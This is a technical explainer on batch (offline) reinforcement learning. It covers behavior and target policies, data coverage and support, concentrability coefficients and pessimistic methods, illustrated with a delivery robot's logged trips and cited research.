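# Batch reinforcement learning from one behavior policy: what the logged data can and cannot support

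## What batch reinforcement learning is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each decision changes the situation for the next. In its usual form, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts how it acts to accumulate more reward over time. In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, with no trial and error of its own.

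Batch reinforcement learning suits problems in which experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a robot cannot crash thousands of times to learn, and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments. Someone with logged data from such a domain may want to know how well a new decision rule would do, or may want to find the best rule the data can yield. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that the first task is called prediction, or policy evaluation, and the second is called control, or policy optimization.

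### States, actions, rewards and values

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to customers, and at ten points on every trip it must choose how to drive on. It can continue at normal speed ("normal"), speed up ("fast"), or continue with its automatic emergency stop switched off ("override"). When the robot returns, staff check it and enter a single number for the trip, 1 if there was no accident and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows the outcome before that check.

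The standard mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes its components. A state describes the current situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. An action is one of the available choices, such as a direction of movement or a drug. A transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the immediate payoff, or its average if the payoff is partly random.

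"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A state therefore has to include everything from the past that still affects what follows. The number of the current choice is not enough, because an accident at the robot's second choice spoils the outcome that staff enter after the tenth. It is safe to use the full record of the trip so far as the state, which consists of the sensor readings and the choices already made. A shorter state works only if the details it omits don't affect what follows.

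A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Formally, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, so a policy may be random. Running a policy from start to end produces a trajectory, which for the robot is one complete trip with its ten states, ten actions and final outcome. The probability of a particular sequence of states and actions over $H$ steps is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h),$$

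where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. A different policy changes only the factors $\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$. The streets, the pedestrians and the brakes, which enter through $\rho$ and $P$, stay as they were. Much of what anyone can do with a log of another policy's decisions rests on this separation.

The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, which is ten here. Some tasks have no natural end, so a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 keeps their total reward finite by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a parcel delivered a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 times as much as one delivered now. Chen and colleagues call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon. It equals 100 in this case, and the discounted total cannot exceed it if no single reward exceeds 1. The discount is unnecessary for the robot's trips because they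 have a fixed end.

The value of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

The robot receives a reward of 0 for each of its first nine choices and then 1 or 0 at the end, so the value of a driving policy is the probability of a trip without an accident. Applying the same definition from any intermediate state $s$ onward gives the value $V^\pi(s)$ of that state.

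The action-value function, or Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Averaging it over the policy's choices gives the value of the state, $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$. Suppose that in some state at the tenth choice, 98 percent of trips end well after "normal" and 93 percent after "fast". A policy that picks "normal" with probability 0.9 and "fast" with probability 0.1 has value $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.93 = 0.975$ in that state. The Q-function also shows where that policy could improve, since choosing "fast" over "normal" in this state lowers the chance that the trip ends well by five percentage points.

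### Batch, online and in between

In online learning, the policy being trained collects its own data. It acts, the program updates it, and the updated policy acts again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares this with classic off-policy learning, in which the program stores all past experience in a buffer and trains on what earlier versions of the policy did, while each new version still gathers more data. In offline learning, the data is collected once, training never touches the environment, and the new policy first acts after training ends.

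"Off-policy" is a wider term than "offline", covering any method that can learn about one policy from the actions of another, whether or not fresh data keep arriving. Levine and colleagues point out that almost any off-policy method becomes an offline one if the user fills the buffer with the log and sets the number of new samples to zero, but that the result is often poor. A program that collects its own data soon corrects an overestimate of an action's value, because it tries the action and receives less reward than it predicted. With a fixed log, the error goes uncorrected until deployment.

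The word "batch" has caused some confusion because it can also describe a program that takes in a batch of data, updates its policy, and then gathers another batch. Levine and colleagues report that Lange and co-authors introduced the qualifiers "pure" and "growing" in 2012 to distinguish the two meanings, and prefer the term "offline" for the same reason. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, classifies the repeated rounds separately as the "low-adaptive" setting, which lies between online and offline learning. In this setting, the policy changes only a few times relative to the number of samples, but each change brings a new kind of data. An example is a delivery company that sends out a revised policy every month and retrains on the results.

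Usage has since mostly settled on treating "offline" and "batch" as synonyms. Che writes "offline or batch", and Chen and colleagues likewise give both names to learning from historical data without further interaction. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still avoids "batch" as ambiguous. In the strict sense, which is the relevant one when experiments are risky, both words mean learning from one log, with no more data collected before the decision.

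### Where the batch setting came from

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) gave an early formal statement of the problem in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. The learner is given a finite set of four-tuples, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state, and has to produce a policy as close as possible to the best one. Their algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, turns this into a series of ordinary regression problems, in which a program learns to predict a number from examples. Ernst and colleagues had described the procedure in an earlier paper and named it in the 2005 article.

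It begins with a Q-function that is zero everywhere. In each round the program goes through all the four-tuples $(s, a, r, s')$ and computes for each one a target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{N-1}(s', a'),$$

that is, the reward actually received plus the best value that the previous round's estimate assigns to the next state. It then fits a regression that predicts these targets from the pairs $(s,a)$, and the fitted function becomes $\hat{Q}_N$. When the rounds stop, the new policy takes in each state the action with the highest estimated value.

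For the robot's log, $\gamma$ is set to 1 because the trips have a fixed end. Reward appears only at the tenth choice, so the first round is informative only about that choice. The second round estimates the value of the ninth choice from the best available tenth choice. After ten rounds, the value estimates for the first choice reflect the outcome of the trip. Any regression method can be used. Ernst and colleagues tested several based on decision trees and found that ensembles of trees did well.

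They made no particular assumption about how the four-tuples were collected, so the data could come from one long trajectory or many short ones. This makes the method general, but it leaves open whether the data are good enough. The maximum in the target is taken over every available action, including any that the log does not contain. The regression still returns a value for those actions, but no observation supports it. In *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007) were more explicit about the source of the data. They posed the task as learning a good policy from a "sufficiently rich" trajectory generated by another policy, and proved bounds on the error after a finite amount of data. Whether a trajectory is rich enough depends on both the policy that generated it and the policy one wants to learn about.

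### The policy that made the log and the policy in question

The behavior policy is the policy that chose the logged actions. *Learning from the Test* (2026) applies the term to a single existing policy or a set of them, and to anything from random exploration to expert demonstrations. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that where experiments are risky, the behavior policy is usually a single policy, fixed in advance so that those responsible can approve it. A behavior policy that is also the standard a new policy must meet is called the baseline. The target policy is the one that someone wants to deploy or whose value they want to estimate.

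A log of this sort consists of policy-induced data, meaning whole trajectories produced by running a policy, so a state appears only if the behavior policy's earlier choices led there. Xiao and colleagues distinguish this from data in which each state-action pair is drawn independently from some fixed distribution. To collect independent pairs for the robot, an engineer would have to place it directly at its eighth choice, with a chosen history behind it, and order "fast", which is possible in a good simulator but not on a street. The difference is easy to overlook because much of the theory, including most of the offline chapter by Chen and colleagues, assumes independent pairs to keep the mathematics simple. Chen and colleagues note that the results often extend to data from a single continuous trajectory.

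The support of a behavior policy $\pi_b$ is the set of state-action pairs to which it gives a probability above zero, $\{(s,a) : \pi_b(a \mid s) > 0\}$. Support is a property of the policy, not of any particular log, so a rare pair can be in the support and still be missing from a log of ten thousand trips.

Occupancy is a matter of frequency. It is the distribution that records how often a policy visits each state-action pair; at step $h$ it is

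$$d_h^\pi(s,a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_h = s,\, a_h = a).$$

If a robot picks "normal" with probability 0.9 and "fast" with probability 0.1 at every point, then, ignoring sensor readings, the occupancy of "fast at the third choice, after two normals" is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, or about 810 trips in 10,000. Occupancy depends on how likely the policy is to reach a state as well as on what it chooses there. A policy could have a definite rule for what to do after an "override" and still have zero occupancy in every state that follows one, because it never overrides. For tasks without an end, occupancy is defined by weighting each visit by the discount and rescaling the weights so that they sum to one.

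Occupancy matters because it determines the value of a policy completely once the rewards are given:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^\pi(s,a)\, r_h(s,a).$$

Two policies in the same environment face the same rewards and differ only in how often they visit each state-action pair. The log contains information about rewards only for the pairs that the behavior policy visited. Coverage is how well the log represents the pairs that a target policy visits. A batch learner cannot improve its coverage, which is "inherited from the behavior policy" (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*).

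### The robot's log and three candidate policies

At each of the ten choices, the delivery company's baseline independently picks "normal" with probability 0.9 and "fast" with probability 0.1, regardless of the state. It never picks "override". The company knows these probabilities exactly because they are settings in the robot's software. For many real logs, the exact probabilities are not available.

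The log contains 100,000 choices from 10,000 trips. About 90,000 choices are "normal", about 10,000 are "fast", and none are "override". Each trip has a single outcome, 1 or 0, and the log doesn't link an accident to any particular choice. The baseline's value can be estimated directly as the share of trips without an accident.

The company would like faster deliveries and is considering three replacements. Like the baseline, each uses the same probabilities at every choice.

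| Policy | normal | fast | override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The reward counts accidents and ignores speed, so the question is how safe each replacement would be. Policy A doubles the rate of an action that the baseline already takes fairly often. Policy B also uses a logged action, but takes it ten times in a row on every trip. Policy C stays close to the baseline in most respects and chooses "fast" at the same rate, but at one choice in twenty it switches off the emergency stop, which the baseline never did in the 10,000 trips.

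## Why the data come from one baseline policy

The delivery company could find out what "override" does by switching off the emergency stop on a few hundred trips, but a bad result would hurt pedestrians. The company therefore uses data logged under its existing policy. Xiao and colleagues describe the same problem in healthcare, education, autonomous driving and hazard management.

### How one policy comes to fill the log

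Untested actions are especially risky when their effects take a long time to appear. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives crop management and clinical tests as examples, because assessing a treatment can take several years. A grower who applied a mistaken treatment to every field could repeat the mistake for several seasons before noticing it in the harvests. The paper adds that most learned policies run on many separate devices at once, which engineers cannot patch quickly.

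The need for approval in advance also favors a single policy. A hospital board can examine a fixed rule, but it would struggle with a program that changes its rule as data come in, because it would have to judge every rule the program might adopt. An approved policy can still include some randomness, as the robot's baseline does by choosing "fast" 10 percent of the time.

Often nobody plans the data collection, and the log is a by-product of a system already in use. A car that records video on ordinary journeys builds up such a log. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) observe in *NeoRL*, a set of test problems for offline learning, that operators of production systems usually stick to cautious actions handed down from their predecessors. Laroche and colleagues mention that experts often design dialogue systems before engineers optimize them, so the early conversations all follow the experts' rules.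 Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025), who have applied offline learning in various industries for years, report in *NeoRL-2* that deployed control systems produce "extremely conservative" data.

The system that produced the log is usually also the one a new policy would replace, so the new policy should be compared with it. Qin and colleagues point out that the log can understate how well that system performs. Engineers sometimes add random variation to a working policy to make its data more diverse, which lowers the reward. A new policy can then beat the average reward in the log and still do worse than the working policy without the variation. When Qin and colleagues compared offline methods with the working policy without the variation, many did not clearly outperform it. In nearly half of the tasks, simply imitating the logged actions did better than the more elaborate methods. If the delivery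 company had added the "fast" choices only to get more varied data, the fair comparison would be with a robot that always picks "normal".

### What "safe" means here

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning an "overloaded term". In safe policy improvement, a new policy is safe if it is unlikely to be much worse than the baseline, even though the data are limited. With a margin $\zeta$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the requirement is

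$$\Pr\left(V^{\pi} \ge V^{\pi_b} - \zeta\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability reflects the uncertainty about the environment that remains given the logged data. The robot's value is its probability of completing a trip without an accident, so $\zeta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$ would mean 95 percent confidence that the replacement has at most one more accident per 1,000 trips than the baseline. This definition of safety doesn't limit the baseline's own accident rate, so if the baseline has an accident on 5 percent of its trips, a replacement that does the same counts as safe.

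A different line of research sets a fixed limit on harm. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each step a cost as well as a reward, and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $\kappa$. A policy can meet such a limit and still do more harm than the baseline. Suppose the limit is one accident per 100 trips and the baseline has one per 1,000. A policy with five per 1,000 meets the limit but has five times as many accidents as the baseline.

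Keeping a policy within a cost limit is hard when the only evidence is a log. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested seven methods on data that included nine datasets from a driving simulator. They scaled the costs so that the limit was 1. A policy that imitated all the logged driving had an average cost of 2.06. Imitating only the trajectories within the limit reduced the cost to 0.58, but the average reward also fell from 0.42 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is the highest reward recorded for the task. One method based on Q-functions kept the cost at 0.06, but its reward was slightly below the lowest recorded. Liu and colleagues attribute such extremes to errors in the estimated cost. If the estimate is too low, the penalty for dangerous actions nearly disappears, and if it is too high, the policy becomes overly cautious.

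Research on safe exploration studies how a learner can avoid causing harm while it gathers its own data. A batch learner doesn't gather data, so it can cause harm only after it is deployed.

### What a careful baseline leaves out

A baseline that avoids accidents also avoids the situations from which someone could learn how accidents happen. Suppose that none of the 10,000 robot trips ended in an accident. If the trips are independent and the baseline's true accident rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 0.05:

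$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003.$$

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the baseline has no more than about 3 accidents per 10,000 trips.

The bound is much weaker for unusual trips. Only about 16 of the 10,000 trips contain five or more "fast" choices, and 16 trips without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 17 percent for trips of that kind. No trip contains an "override", so the log cannot rule out even a 100 percent accident rate for trips with one.

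A learning algorithm's output may not reveal this gap. Every outcome in the clean log is 1, so fitted Q-iteration with decision trees would average only ones. After ten rounds it would estimate a value of 1 for every action in every state, including "override". The log also has no examples of "fast" going wrong, so the algorithm cannot learn when the robot should slow down. Such a log does support imitating the baseline. A new policy needs more data the further it departs from the baseline, and Xiao and colleagues proved that the amount can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

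The balance of cautious and risky behavior in a log also affects what a method learns. Liu and colleagues removed the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of some datasets, so that high rewards appeared only with high costs. In one group of simulated tasks, policies trained on these data usually had high costs too. When they instead removed the high-reward trajectories from the high-cost half, the learned policies tended to be safer.

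Some logs contain many bad outcomes. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients whose blood pressure has collapsed because of an infection. Between 28 and 43 percent of the patients in the external test data died in the hospital. The difficulty was that the learned rule departed far from practice. It would start vasopressin in 87 percent of these patients, but clinicians had started it in 31 percent, so for more than half of the patients the rule recommended a drug they never received. Treatment in line with the rule was associated with 19 percent lower odds of death. That association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or weighted the parts of the reward equally. They call for randomized trials before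 anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

### Logs from several policies

Hospital records can also come from more than one policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues derived their rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, where many clinicians made the decisions. In the data they used to test it, clinicians started vasopressin in 20 percent of patients across 208 US hospitals, but in almost half of patients at a single Boston hospital.

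The standard test data are also mixed. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released *D4RL*, a collection of simulated tasks that researchers still use, for instance in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Liu and colleagues built DSRL, which serves the same purpose for learning under a cost limit.

| Dataset | Source of the data | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL, "medium" | A policy whose training stopped early, run for a million steps | One |
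| D4RL, "medium-replay" | Everything recorded while training a policy to "medium" level | Many, in succession |
| D4RL, "medium-expert" | Equal parts expert and weaker data | Two |
| D4RL, robotic hand, "human" | 25 human demonstrations per task | Human behavior |
| NeoRL | Policies of similar quality, in most tasks with noise on 20 percent of actions | Three per quality level |
| DSRL | Several algorithms trained under varying cost limits, then merged and filtered | Many |

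Only the "medium" data come from a single fixed policy, as the robot's log does, and even they lack some of the log's typical features. An approved baseline may be far from optimal, but according to Xiao and colleagues, the promising results in this field almost always rest on data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider this condition unrealistic and warn that it favors methods that exploit it.

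### When one averaged policy can stand in for many

A mixed log can often be treated as if one policy had produced it. Suppose policy $\pi_i$ acted on a share $w_i$ of the trajectories and visits state $s$ with frequency $d^{\pi_i}(s)$. The averaged behavior policy is

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d^{\pi_i}(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_i w_i\, d^{\pi_i}(s)}.$$

This is the share of visits to $s$ that were followed by action $a$, so a policy has more weight in the states it visits often. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that running $\bar\pi$ gives the same occupancy as the mixture, and therefore the same value. Their theorem also covers policies that remember earlier steps of a trajectory. It applies to data logged while a policy was training, such as "medium-replay", if we treat each trajectory's policy as a random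 draw from all the policies that acted.

Equal occupancy doesn't guarantee the same distribution of trajectories. Suppose the delivery company had run "always normal" on half of its trips and "always fast" on the other half. Suppose also that staff had recorded each accident at the choice where it happened, and that the risk of a choice didn't depend on earlier ones. The state would then only need to include the number of the current choice, and $\bar\pi$ would pick "normal" and "fast" with probability 0.5 each at all ten choices. It would have the same expected number of accidents per trip as the mixture. But half of the logged trips would consist of ten "fast" choices, compared with only one trip in 1,024 under $\bar\pi$.

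This does no harm to methods that learn from single steps, such as fitted Q-iteration, because they rely on occupancy, but it can ruin methods that use whole trajectories. Importance weighting, for example, estimates a target policy's value by weighting each trip's outcome by the probability of the trip's actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behavior policy. For policy B, which always picks "fast", the correct weight of an all-"fast" trip is $1/0.5 = 2$. With $\bar\pi$ in the denominator, the weight is 1,024, which makes the estimate 512 times too large. Fu and colleagues warn of this kind of bias for the D4RL datasets collected by controllers with memory.

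The error disappears if the state is the full record of the trip so far. After one "fast" choice, that record shows which of the two policies is in use, so $\bar\pi$ continues with "fast" and reproduces the logged trips exactly. But this creates far more states, each with less data.

Adding recorded variables to the state doesn't help if an unrecorded factor determined which policy acted. If the most experienced doctors take the sickest patients and the record doesn't show how sick they are, those doctors' treatments will look worse than they are. The theorem assumes that all the policies faced the same environment, which isn't true here. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit the source of the infection, which could affect both treatment and survival.

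Filtering by outcome causes a similar problem. To keep the data in DSRL diverse, Liu and colleagues removed some trajectories wherever many had similar total rewards and costs. Suppose the company did this to a log with 10 accidents in 10,000 trips, keeping all 10 trips with accidents but only 90 of the others. The accident rate in the log would rise from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, although neither the robot nor the streets had changed. The averaged policy cannot account for this, because the filter distorts what effects actions appear to have as well as how often they appear.

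Even where averaging is valid, the average policy may be a poor baseline. No clinician follows the average policy of five hospitals, and a rule that improves on it could still do worse than the best hospital's current policy. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, note that nobody can write a doctor's policy as a formula. Their method recommends a change only where the log contains enough cases to support it, and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. If the log records who acted on each trajectory, an analyst can also keep the policies separate, and some estimators use this information.

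## Which support assumption the question needs

### Two environments with the same log

Suppose that "normal" and "fast" never cause an accident, and that two cities differ only in what follows an "override". Switching off the emergency stop makes no difference in the first city, but in the second it always leads to an accident before the trip ends. The baseline never picks "override", so the company would record the same kind of log in both cities.

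The argument works for any two environments that agree on every state-action pair the baseline can reach. A trajectory containing a pair on which the environments differ has probability zero in both. Every other trajectory contains only pairs on which they agree, so it is equally likely in both and earns the same rewards. A log $D$ of any length therefore satisfies

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M_1}(D) = \Pr\nolimits_{M_2}(D),$$

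where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two environments. A method that works from the log alone gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, in both cities, and more trips won't change that. Yet policy C, which picks "override" at one choice in twenty, does so at least once on $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40$ percent of its trips. Its value is 1 in the first city and about 0.6 in the second. An estimate of 0.8 would be wrong by 0.2 in either city, and any other estimate would be wrong by more than that in one of them.

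Statisticians call a quantity identified if the assumptions and the distribution of the observed data determine it uniquely. Rawat separates this from estimation, which deals with the errors that come from a finite sample. Better estimation cannot recover the value of policy C, because that value is not identified. Recovering it would require a further assumption about "override" or new data.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the gap with a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions, called arms. The log contains only the first arm, which gives a reward half the time. They fitted several reward models to this log. The models' predictions differed little for the first arm, but about ten times as much for the second. A policy trained on the whole range of models did well when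 the second arm was better, because it tried that arm after deployment and kept choosing it if it gave a reward. Trying the arm means collecting new data, which the delivery company cannot risk with "override".

### Support for actions and for states

The weakest useful condition is action support. A target policy $\pi$ has it if the baseline sometimes takes every action that $\pi$ might take:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_b(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ that } \pi \text{ can reach.}$$

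This condition applies when the question is whether an unlimited log would reveal the value of one particular policy. Policies A and B have action support because they use only "normal" and "fast". Policy C lacks it, even though C moves only 5 percent of the baseline's probability to a different action at each choice, compared with 10 percent for A and 90 percent for B. The amount of probability a policy moves therefore doesn't determine whether it has action support.

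Occupancy support also requires the states themselves to appear:

$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d_h^{\pi_b}(s,a) > 0 \quad \text{for all } h, s, a.$$

If the log consists of whole trajectories and the target policy will start from the same states, action support already guarantees that the behavior policy has some chance of reaching every state the target policy can reach. The behavior policy sometimes takes whatever first action the target policy takes, so it sometimes reaches the same second state, and so on to the end of the trajectory.

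The guarantee fails if the starting states change. Suppose the company opens a second depot in a hilly district. The baseline's software uses the same probabilities there, 0.9 and 0.1, as everywhere else, so policy A still has action support. But the log contains no trips on hills, so we can't learn from it what "fast" does on them. The same problem arises when state-action pairs are drawn independently, because we can't tell from the action probabilities in a state whether that state was ever sampled.

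### How much coverage

Support is a matter of yes or no. The concentrability coefficient measures how far the target policy's occupancy departs from the baseline's:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{h,s,a}\; \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_b}(s,a)},$$

where the maximum runs over the pairs that $\pi$ visits. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it in nearly the same way for tasks without a fixed end, with the distribution of the data in the denominator. A coefficient of 10 means that the target policy visits no pair more than ten times as often as the baseline does. It is relevant to the question of how much data an evaluation or an improvement needs.

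The table gives the ratios for the robot's first choice, where the occupancy of an action is simply its probability.

| Policy | normal | fast | override | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | not used | 1 |
| A | 0.89 | 2 | not used | 2 |
| B | 0 | 10 | not used | 10 |
| C | 0.94 | 1 | 0.05/0 | infinite |

Over later choices the ratios can multiply, so the coefficient for a whole trip may be far larger.

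The coefficient is finite exactly when occupancy support holds if there are finitely many states and actions, but with continuous states or actions it can be infinite even when occupancy support holds. For example, if the robot could choose any speed, the baseline might pick high speeds so rarely that the ratio grows without limit as the speed rises. Steier notes that an infinite coefficient rules out consistent improvement unless one makes further assumptions.

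The coefficient is never below 1, because both occupancies sum to 1 and one cannot be smaller everywhere. The baseline compared with itself has a ratio of 1 at every pair it visits, so

$$C^{\pi_b} = 1.$$

This is why one can always use a baseline's own log to look for a policy that is no worse than the baseline. The log covers the baseline as well as any log of that length could, even if the baseline is a poor policy and has tried very little. The same log may not support finding a near-optimal policy, because the best policy may use "override" or drive in a way the baseline hardly ever does.

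### Rare actions in a finite log

Suppose the company's software had been set to pick "override" at the first choice with probability 0.0001. Policy C would then have action support at that choice, with a ratio of $0.05/0.0001 = 500$. But the chance that 10,000 trips contain no "override" at the first choice is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37 percent, and the chance that they contain exactly one is about the same. If only one trip has "override" at the first choice and it ends well, a learner that uses simple averages would estimate the success rate of "override" as 1.

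Choosing the action with the highest average reward can fail even when most of the data comes from the best action. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit whose best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while every other arm gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. If the log contains one pull of a bad arm and that pull returned 1, the bad arm has the highest average. They proved that for any log of at least 500 samples there is a bandit problem in which choosing the highest average loses almost 0.3 in expected reward, even though at least 91 percent of the data comes from the best arm.

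Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain where the loss comes from. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the error of an estimated Q-function at step $h$, meaning the true expected reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. It is negative where the estimate is too high. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ always picks the action with the highest estimate, its shortfall against the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

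$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; -\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h].$$

The second sum follows the trajectories of the best policy, which does not depend on chance events in the log. The first follows the trajectories of the learned policy, which tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high. Even if the estimation errors average to zero over all logs, they do not average to zero over the actions this policy chooses. Jin and colleagues call this a "spurious correlation".

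A state can also be too rare in the log for its actions to be judged reliably. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) examines methods that accept an action if its probability within a state is high enough. If the log contains a state only twice, an action taken on one of those visits has an estimated probability of one half, but the log shows only one outcome for it. In one of the paper's small test problems, such methods did worse as the log grew, because rare events began to appear, and recovered only when the log was very large. The paper therefore applies the threshold to the estimated frequency of the state and action together. The resulting method competes with the best policy that seldom leaves the pairs above the threshold.

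### Covering one policy or all of them

Much of the earlier theory assumed a stronger condition, that the data cover every policy anyone could run:

$$C_{\text{all}} = \max_{\pi} C^{\pi} < \infty.$$

A log of this kind lets a learner evaluate any candidate policy, so it can search for the best one with no special caution about rare pairs. Careful baselines do not produce such logs. The robot could follow a policy that always overrides, which makes $C_{\text{all}}$ infinite. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues point out that physicians seldom or never choose treatments with a poor prognosis, so hospital records fail the condition even when they contain plenty of good treatment. In a bandit where the behavior policy picks the good arm 99.9 percent of the time, the coefficient for the good arm is about 1.001, but a bad arm that nobody wants to use raises $C_{\text{all}}$ to 1,000.

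Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that covering the best policy is enough. They write $C^*$ for its coefficient and consider a problem with $S$ states, rewards between 0 and 1, an effective horizon of $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and $N$ state-action pairs drawn independently. Their method uses pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of an action according to how little data there is on it. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, the expected shortfall of the learned policy is at most

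$$\min\left(L,\; \sqrt{C^* S L^5 / N}\right).$$

The amount of data needed for a given shortfall thus grows in proportion to $C^*$. With expert data, where the behavior policy is practically the best policy and $C^*$ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly $1/N$, the bound improves to $S L^4/N$. Having 100 times as much data then reduces the bound by a factor of 100, compared with 10 in the general case.

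They also proved that no method can do better, in the worst case, than

$$\min\left(L,\; \sqrt{(C^*-1)\, S L^3 / N} + S L^2 / N\right)$$

for $\gamma \ge 0.5$, again apart from constants. The two bounds can be far apart in practice. With 100 states, $C^* = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a permitted shortfall of 1 out of a possible 100, the first asks for about $2 \times 10^{12}$ samples and the second for about $10^8$. They show how the need for data scales, but a company could not use them to decide how many trips to record. Steier reports that Li and co-authors have since settled the worst-case rate for problems with finitely many states, using methods that estimate the environment's transition probabilities.

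The analysis also holds when the learned policy is compared with any other policy instead of the best one. If that policy is the baseline, the coefficient is 1, and the general bound limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the baseline on average.

Jin and colleagues make no coverage assumption at all. They require only that the logged rewards and next states come from the environment in question, and the data may consist of whole trajectories. Their method subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from each estimated value. If the penalties are large enough to exceed the estimation error at every pair with high probability, the sum that follows the learned policy can no longer add to the shortfall, and what remains is

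$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The expectation is taken over only the best policy's trajectories. In a finite problem without random transitions, the penalty for a state-action pair is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the log, so only the counts along the best trajectory affect the bound, and having little data on bad actions does not weaken it. If the log lacks the best policy's actions, the bound becomes large, and a matching lower bound shows that no other method could do much better in the worst case.

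### What a function class adds

A robot with a camera can encounter far more states than a log can hold, so its learner has to generalize from the states in the log. It does this by choosing its Q-function from a limited class $\mathcal{F}$, such as linear functions or neural networks of a certain size. The theory then needs assumptions about both the class and the data.

Realizability means that the class contains the Q-function of the best policy, $Q^* \in \mathcal{F}$. Bellman completeness is a stronger requirement. It concerns the average of the targets that fitted Q-iteration computes from an estimate $f$,

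$$\mathcal{T}f(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a')\right],$$

and demands that $\mathcal{T}f$ belong to $\mathcal{F}$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. Each round needs this, because $\mathcal{T}f$ is the correct answer to its regression.

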